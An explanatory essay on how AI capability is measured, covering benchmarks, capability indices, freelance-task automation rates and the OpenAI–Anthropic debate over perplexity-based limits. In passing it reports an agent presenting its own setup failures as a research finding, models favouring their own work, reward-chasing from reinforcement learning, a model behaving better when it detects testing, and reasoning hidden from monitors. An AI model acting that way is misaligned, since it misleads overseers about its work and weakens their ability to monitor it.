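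A model can also rank first on a benchmark and still be far from good enough for the work it tests. The benchmark AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take people several weeks, with information spread across thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the marking criteria, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

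### Forecasting scores from a few components

Some research seems to contradict the claim that a general factor can't predict a system's performance. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size, training data and training compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto replaced these inputs with the models' benchmark scores.

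They took about 100 public models and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to a few numbers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those numbers to scores on some other task. With a single component S, the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bS)))

Suppose weak models with S = 1 score 10% on the new task and better ones with S = 2 score 25%. The odds of success have tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3. If they triple again with each further step, a model with S = 3 will score 50% and one with S = 4 will score 75%. A straight line through the first two points would give only 55% for the last model.

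Ruan and colleagues could use simpler benchmarks that involved no agents to predict how well GPT-4 did on agent tasks. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth curve whose start was already visible in smaller models' results.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* later tested this method in the BIG-Bench Hard prediction test described earlier, where principal components did better than model size. The thesis criticises the method for ignoring measurement error. Principal components also pick up quirks of the particular benchmarks, which do not help predict performance on a new one.

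Observational scaling laws forecast actual scores as well as ranks, but only if some models have already tried the new task. In the example, the 10% and 25% scores determine a and b. Without them, the formula gives no prediction for a model with S = 4. Zhu's predictions of hidden benchmarks also relied on other models' scores on those benchmarks. These successes show that researchers can predict how a new model will do on a task that older models have attempted. They are much weaker evidence that researchers can predict performance on a task no model has attempted, which is often what an employer wants to know.

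### Could a model work at Epoch AI?

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

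*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch staff marked the models' outputs against the criteria they would use for a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria. That doesn't mean they could take over 65% of the work, because the paper also explains that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The criteria that models met may also have been the easier ones.

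Some of the mistakes were failures of judgment that a knowledge exam would be unlikely to detect. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style of chart, but crammed so much into its own charts that they were hard to read.

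*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on the next round, in November, which again covered six models. None met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

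If the two rounds are comparable, the newer Astra gained about five points on the index and nothing on Epoch's work, while the newer Fable gained on both. According to thezvi, many users complained that GPT-6.2 Astra solved very hard problems but misunderstood what they wanted. Most benchmarks specify the task exactly, so they can easily miss this weakness.

The models' failure on every task partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop a task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will be ones that models fail. The study is also small, and its tasks come from a single organisation. Its results are better evidence that the index can miss large differences between models than that models can't do office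 work.

Epoch AI set the index's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and the scale has no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's score as 174. That puts it ahead of earlier models, but no score on the index marks the point at which a model can do a researcher's job.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index directly measures whether AI agents' work is good enough. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, worth $600 each on average, in fields including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. An agent tries to produce what the client asked for, and human evaluators compare the result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

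| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best at launch | 2.5% |
| mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The middle figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. Some of the increase is due to better software around the models. By mid-2026 the agents could operate graphical programs directly, which matters a great deal for 3D design projects.

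The agents rank in mostly the same order on this test as on Epoch's index. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied on the index at 169, and Anthropic's table lists an automation rate of about 21% for both. Fable 5.2 is five points higher on the index and has about twice the automation rate. An analyst who knew only the index scores could have predicted this order, but not that an agent scoring 169 would automate about one project in five.

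Gemini 3 Pro does not fit even this order. It scored 99.4% on the Korean mathematics exam described earlier, but its automation rate was 1.25%, or three of 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that the model ranked behind much older systems.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with AI judges. The judges ranked the models correctly but overestimated their automation rates, by a factor of about two and a half for Claude Opus 4.8 and almost three for GPT-5.5. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the file in the right program and inspect the geometry, which is the kind of work AI agents are worst at.

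### Why the average can mislead a user

Even an accurate average score may not tell people whether to use a system, because they may not be able to tell which tasks it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines the consequences with an economic model in which tasks are points on a line. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates those in between. The right answer drifts randomly along the line, so nearby tasks tend to have more similar answers than distant ones.

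Suppose two known points are a distance X apart. At a distance d from one of them, the expected squared error of the AI's estimate is

d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and it averages X/6 over the whole gap. Wide gaps add more error than narrow ones because the error inside them is larger and more tasks fall inside them.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge is on a long span for 80% of the walk, so the average length of the span she is on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. An engineer who averaged the spans would think the bridge safer than it is for someone crossing it. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

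To turn errors into value, Gans assumes that using the AI on a task is worth 1 minus the error divided by q, where q is the amount of error the user can tolerate. Doing without the AI is worth 0. If q is 1, the user can accept an average gap of up to 6. The two-span example then gives these values per task:

| How the user decides | Value per task |
|---|---|
| Expected from the average span of 5 | +0.17 |
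| Uses the AI for everything | −0.13 |
| Uses it only in short gaps | +0.13 |
| Uses it wherever the expected error is below 1 | +0.24 |

A user who relied on the AI for every task would be worse off than without it, even though its average score suggests that it is worth using. The AI becomes valuable once she knows which tasks it does reliably.

Doubling the number of known points shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4. Using the AI for everything is then worth 0.43 per task, so a better model can solve the user's problem even if the user doesn't know where it fails. But in this model, scaling makes an AI more reliable without making its reliability more even. After the doubling, 80% of tasks still fall in the wider gaps. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as wide as the average gap, however many points there are.

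The gap between the average and the user's experience depends on how the benchmark samples tasks. A benchmark that sampled tasks in the proportions users encounter them would give the right figure, 6.8 in the example. Gans argues that a benchmark can make an AI look better than it is by drawing too heavily on areas that the AI's training covers well. This is plausible for exams, since people have written so much about their subjects, but Gans's model is theoretical and doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice. It also puts all tasks on one line. Gans shows that when tasks differ in many ways, users may take a long time to learn where an AI is reliable.

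An AI system's reliability can vary widely within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A breakdown by kind of work gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. With only an overall success rate, a researcher wouldn't know to hand over the monitoring and keep most of the other work.

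### What people infer from one answer

Most users never see a breakdown like that. They try a few questions and guess from the answers what else the system can do. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a right or wrong answer on one question to performance on another, across 79 tasks from the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench.

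People generalised in consistent ways that a computer program could partly predict, but the LLMs' successes and failures often didn't follow the same pattern. As a result, more capable models, including GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

In an invented example, a weak system can answer 60 out of 100 questions and a strong one can answer 80. The weak system makes obvious mistakes, so people trust it with only 40 questions, and it gets 38 right. The strong system impresses them, so they trust it with 90, and it gets 74 right. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, the strong system scores 58 and the weak one scores 36. If a wrong answer loses five points instead, the weak system scores 28 and the strong one scores −6.

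In later experiments, reported in *Human Learning about AI*, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people expect questions that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. If an AI fails an easy question, people think it will probably fail harder ones, and if it solves a hard question, they expect it to solve easier ones. But as the previous section showed, how hard a question is for humans is only a loose guide to whether an AI system will fail it, so this reasoning is less reliable for AI than for a job candidate, where it is sensible.

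Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers were close to what the parent had asked, and others were further off. The two kinds were equally useless, but the second reduced parents' trust in the chatbot and their use of it much more. A person who gave an answer that far off would probably have misunderstood the question completely, and the parents seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person.

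## Should general capability be reported as one number or as a profile?

The answer depends on how people will use the result. One number is usually enough to rank AI systems and track their progress, because scores on different tests mostly rise together. Anyone deciding what work to give a system needs a profile, since two systems with the same total can fail at different things. Lawmakers and AI companies also want a number they can write into rules, and in late 2026 the two leading companies publicly disagreed about which number to use.

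### What one number does well

When tests correlate strongly, it hardly matters which of them go into the total. Take twelve benchmarks that all correlate at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, and divide them into two sets of six. The totals for the two sets correlate at

36 × 0.79 / (6 + 30 × 0.79) = 0.96

although they have no test in common. If scores follow bell curves, the two totals put about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order.

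An index can also remain useful after the tests it is made from become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the exam benchmark MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, but MMLU scores had little room left to rise. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by linking old benchmarks to harder new ones. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

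Laws have to define which systems they cover, and a single number makes that easier. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the scale of a model's initial training, or pretraining, suited regulators because larger runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and because the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

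The laws' threshold for training operations no longer identifies the most capable models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. A capability index would at least measure capability, which is what the laws are concerned with.

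### Weights, scales and units

Weights matter much more when AI systems are compared with people, because the two have such different strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten abilities 10 points, and GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. If knowledge, reading and mathematics each counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%, which is 34 points below a well-educated adult. If the three kinds of memory counted double instead, it would score 50%, and the gap would be 50 points.

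Nobody has to set the Epoch index's weights by hand, but its scale can shift. The ADeLe Team objects that every model's score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, and these change every few months. The team adds that Anthropic discusses the same limitation in its system card for Claude Mythos, the document that describes the model's tests.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index anyway. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method in the Mythos Preview card, explains that this version puts Anthropic's private tests on the same scale as public ones. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few scores link Epoch's data to Anthropic's, so Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

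Small changes in method also change the scores. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the values on the new chart had changed slightly, so the analyst had to recalculate how the index related to another measure of progress.

These shifts are about as large as the gaps between leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 179.4 to 176.4 on Anthropic's. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which may explain the difference. Sampling error is at least as large as these shifts. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90% range from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about six months of progress at 14 points a year.

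A point on the index has no fixed meaning either. An early version measured the frontier's progress as about 0.6 units a year, where the current one has 14 points. That change is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The harder problem is that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in capability. In Epoch's formula, with capability C, difficulty D and slope α, let K be the exponential of C and L the exponential of D. Then

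1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))) = K^α / (K^α + L^α)

so the two scales predict exactly the same scores. But if C rises steadily through 1, 2, 3 and 4, K goes from 2.7 to 7.4, 20 and 55. Progress is steady on one scale and explosive on the other, and no benchmark result can show which is right.

The order of the models stays the same under any such change of scale. A sudden change of pace also remains, because if progress doubles in speed overnight on one scale, it does so on the other. But a gradual speed-up on one scale may disappear on another. This affects how people use the index to judge whether AI is accelerating its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.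 Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. When a policy refers to a doubling of speed, whether that doubling has occurred depends on the scale as well as on the models.

### What an average assumes

Adding up scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* calls this assumption compensability and relaxes it with a formula called the generalised mean:

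Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The s's are scores on n abilities, and p controls how far high scores can offset low ones. When p is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

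Suppose one system scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities and another scores 70 on all of them.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean | 30 | 70 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 70 |

The right rule depends on how tasks use the abilities. We can treat each score as the percentage chance of completing one part of a task, and assume the chances are independent.

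| The task needs | Uneven system succeeds | Even system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| one of the four abilities, picked at random | 70% | 70% |
| all four abilities | 7% | 24% |
| any one of the four | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if each task draws on a single ability. If every task needs all four abilities, the geometric mean ranks the systems correctly, because the chance of success is the product of the four scores and the geometric mean is the fourth root of that product. If tasks can be solved in several ways, an uneven profile is a slight advantage, which none of the means in the table above reflects.

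The case for a strict rule is that abilities often depend on one another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues that reasoning needs working memory, that learning needs lasting memory, and that the weakest component limits a complex machine. It also cites the positive correlations among people's abilities as a sign that these abilities reinforce one another, but this is weaker evidence because Thomson's dice produced such correlations without any reinforcement.

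There are good reasons to average, too. If several tests are noisy measures of one ability, one low score may be due to chance, and the average estimates the ability better than the minimum does. Users can also work around some weaknesses. If a model has poor vision, a company can give it the text of a document instead of a scan, or have a person do the visual step.

Strict rules are also very sensitive to scores near zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces it with a millionth of full marks. GPT-5 then gets 58 on the arithmetic mean, 16 on the geometric and 0 on the harmonic. The geometric mean depends heavily on the replacement value, and would be about 39 if the zero counted as a hundredth of full marks. Raising the memory score from 0 to 30, as in the paper's hypothetical future model, would add only 3 points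 to the arithmetic mean but raise the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

The paper averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing one rule. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. The paper supports this method with GPT-5's score of about 10% to 18% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. That is poor evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and an easier benchmark would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

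### How ADeLe builds a profile

A profile keeps the abilities separate, which postpones the choice of how to average them. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) also uses a model's profile to predict which questions it will get right. Lexin Zhou and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2026, after a preprint in early 2025.

The method starts with the questions. Working from experts' advice, Zhou's team defined 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, including reasoning, attention, comprehension, knowledge of various sciences, and volume, which is how long the task would take a person. A rubric describes the levels of each demand. Prunty and colleagues, who used the same approach for workplace abilities, numbered their levels from 0 to 5. A question at level 0 doesn't need the ability, most adults could meet a level 1 demand, and only a small minority could meet level 5.

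An LLM then applies the rubrics to every benchmark question, giving each a list of 18 demands. These lists show what a benchmark measures before any model takes it. Zhou's team examined 14 benchmarks, comparing the abilities each was supposed to measure with those it did measure. They calculated validity as the number of abilities that were both intended and measured, divided by the number that were either. SciBench, a set of science problems, scored highest at 40%. MMLU-Pro got 17%, and nine benchmarks got 0%, including questions from the SAT and the law school entrance exam. The standard is harsh, since a reasoning test loses marks if it also requires knowledge, but a score of zero means that none of the intended abilities counted as measured.

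Next, a model answers the questions, and researchers plot its success rate against the level of each demand. The level at which performance breaks down is the model's level on that scale. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. Someone who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict that she will fail at three. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her past attempts is much less useful if the heights of the bars are unknown.

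For a new question, the LLM rates the demands and a statistical model estimates the chance of success. The ADeLe Team reports how well this worked for 15 LLMs using AUROC, the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the tested model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the tested model's average accuracy, because the average gives every question the same chance.

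| Questions | Average AUROC | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| new questions from familiar tasks | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The small drop between the rows is the best argument for ADeLe, because the second row covers tasks that were not used to fit the method. The team also reports that one scale alone predicts much worse than all 18 together.

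A method with an AUROC of 0.80 still puts one pair of questions in five in the wrong order. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predicted chances of success are accurate. If a model passed every easy question and failed every hard one, a method that gave it a 90% chance on each easy question and an 80% chance on each hard one would have a perfect AUROC, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to trust the model.

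When the scales are chosen in advance, a model's level stays the same when other models are tested, whereas on the Epoch index it changes. But an ability that nobody put on the list can't appear in the profile. The ADeLe Team found that the initial list matters less than one might expect if researchers then check which scales predict a given model's results. Researchers can use that check to drop useless scales, but not to add missing ones. The first version was for LLMs, and the team still describes extensions to models that handle images or control robots as future work.

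Another possible weakness is that an LLM judges the questions other LLMs will answer, and it might underestimate a demand that LLMs in general fail to detect. Prunty and colleagues think this problem is partly under control, because human experts wrote the rubrics and studies have found that LLMs apply such rubrics much as experts do.

The published results are also old. The 15 models run from Babbage-002, a small relative of GPT-3, to OpenAI's o1, and the team says that far more powerful models and agents have appeared since. Measuring the levels of a model that gets nearly every question right would take harder questions, to find where its performance breaks down. All the predictions were about benchmark questions, which are much shorter and tidier than most paid work.

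### Other profiles

Google DeepMind released a cognitive framework in March 2026 with a different list of abilities from ADeLe's. The ADeLe Team considers the DeepMind framework better grounded than the ten-ability profile of Hendrycks and colleagues, but objects that neither has general scales of difficulty, so neither can be used to predict whether a model will succeed at a particular question.

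The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published AI capability indicators in 2025. Experts assign the levels on these indicators by judgment instead of calculating them from test results. This method is simpler, and the ADeLe Team accepts that it may suit policymakers. But Prunty and colleagues warn that experts' beliefs about what AI can do may quickly become outdated.

Their own method for matching AI systems to workplace tasks relies instead on experts' judgments about the work. They had 410 employees in six occupational fields judge how much each ability mattered for their tasks. A system's suitability for a task depends on its level on each ability, weighted by that ability's importance to the task. Job demands change more slowly than AI does, so only the systems' ability levels need frequent updating.

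Prunty and colleagues point out that a weight isn't the same as a minimum requirement. Suppose reasoning has a weight of 80% and memory 20%. A system at level 5 in reasoning and 0 in memory scores 4.0, while one at 3.5 in both scores 3.5. If the job requires memory of at least level 2, only the second system can do it, despite its lower score. Weighting turns the profile back into an average, so strengths can offset weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to try in a pilot, but not to replace the pilot.

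### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a single measure for a much larger decision, namely how fast the most powerful AI should advance. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, suggests that companies compare models by perplexity, or how well they predict text. The usual form is the logarithm, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

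A token is a word or part of one. A lower log-perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 37% would have a log-perplexity of 0.99, and one that always gave it 47% would have 0.76.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, measured on the company's own code, and matched them to what the models could do:

| Log-perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|
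| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | not yet reached, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and, like Pachocki, would use it alongside other evaluations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

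Perplexity is only loosely comparable to IQ, because an IQ score combines many tests, while perplexity is a single test that OpenAI believes has a high loading on general capability. It is appealing because it doesn't saturate as exams do and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It could therefore serve as an early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

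OpenAI also lists the measure's weaknesses. Companies measure it on different text, so their figures aren't comparable. Predicting text isn't a task users care about. Reasoning at length makes models far more capable but leaves perplexity unchanged. And since text is partly unpredictable, the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, ever smaller improvements will correspond to ever larger gains in ability. So a fall of 0.01, like a point on the Epoch index, doesn't represent a fixed gain in ability.

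Reasoning is the most serious omission. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ very little, despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

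One is that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan made the point with OpenAI's models, setting their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. According to 机器之心, METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in the index.

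Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to manipulate. Under a limit, companies would want their models' loss to look high. They could raise it by adjusting the last stage of pretraining, or by testing on text in an unfamiliar format, without harming the product customers pay for. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan slightly overstates this difference, because a company could also run the index's tests with less reasoning time than the model can use.

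The last drawback concerns safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, they might put smaller models through heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can train a model to chase scores. Kaplan reports automated ratings of misaligned behaviour for four Claude models that went through later training together. The ratings fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan accepts that this is thin evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. OpenAI worries instead that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan grants that this happens but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

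Kaplan proposes replacing the single limit with several measures. Companies would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index calculated after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If companies weighed these measures together, good results on some could offset a bad result on another, as in an average. Letting any one measure trigger a pause would prevent this, as the lowest-score rule does.

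The index in this plan would still have the faults of any single number, and Anthropic calculates its version largely from private benchmarks. Kaplan therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies and test models that the public can't use. In November, Anthropic's strongest such model scored 186.3 on the company's index, almost 7 points above Fable 5.2.
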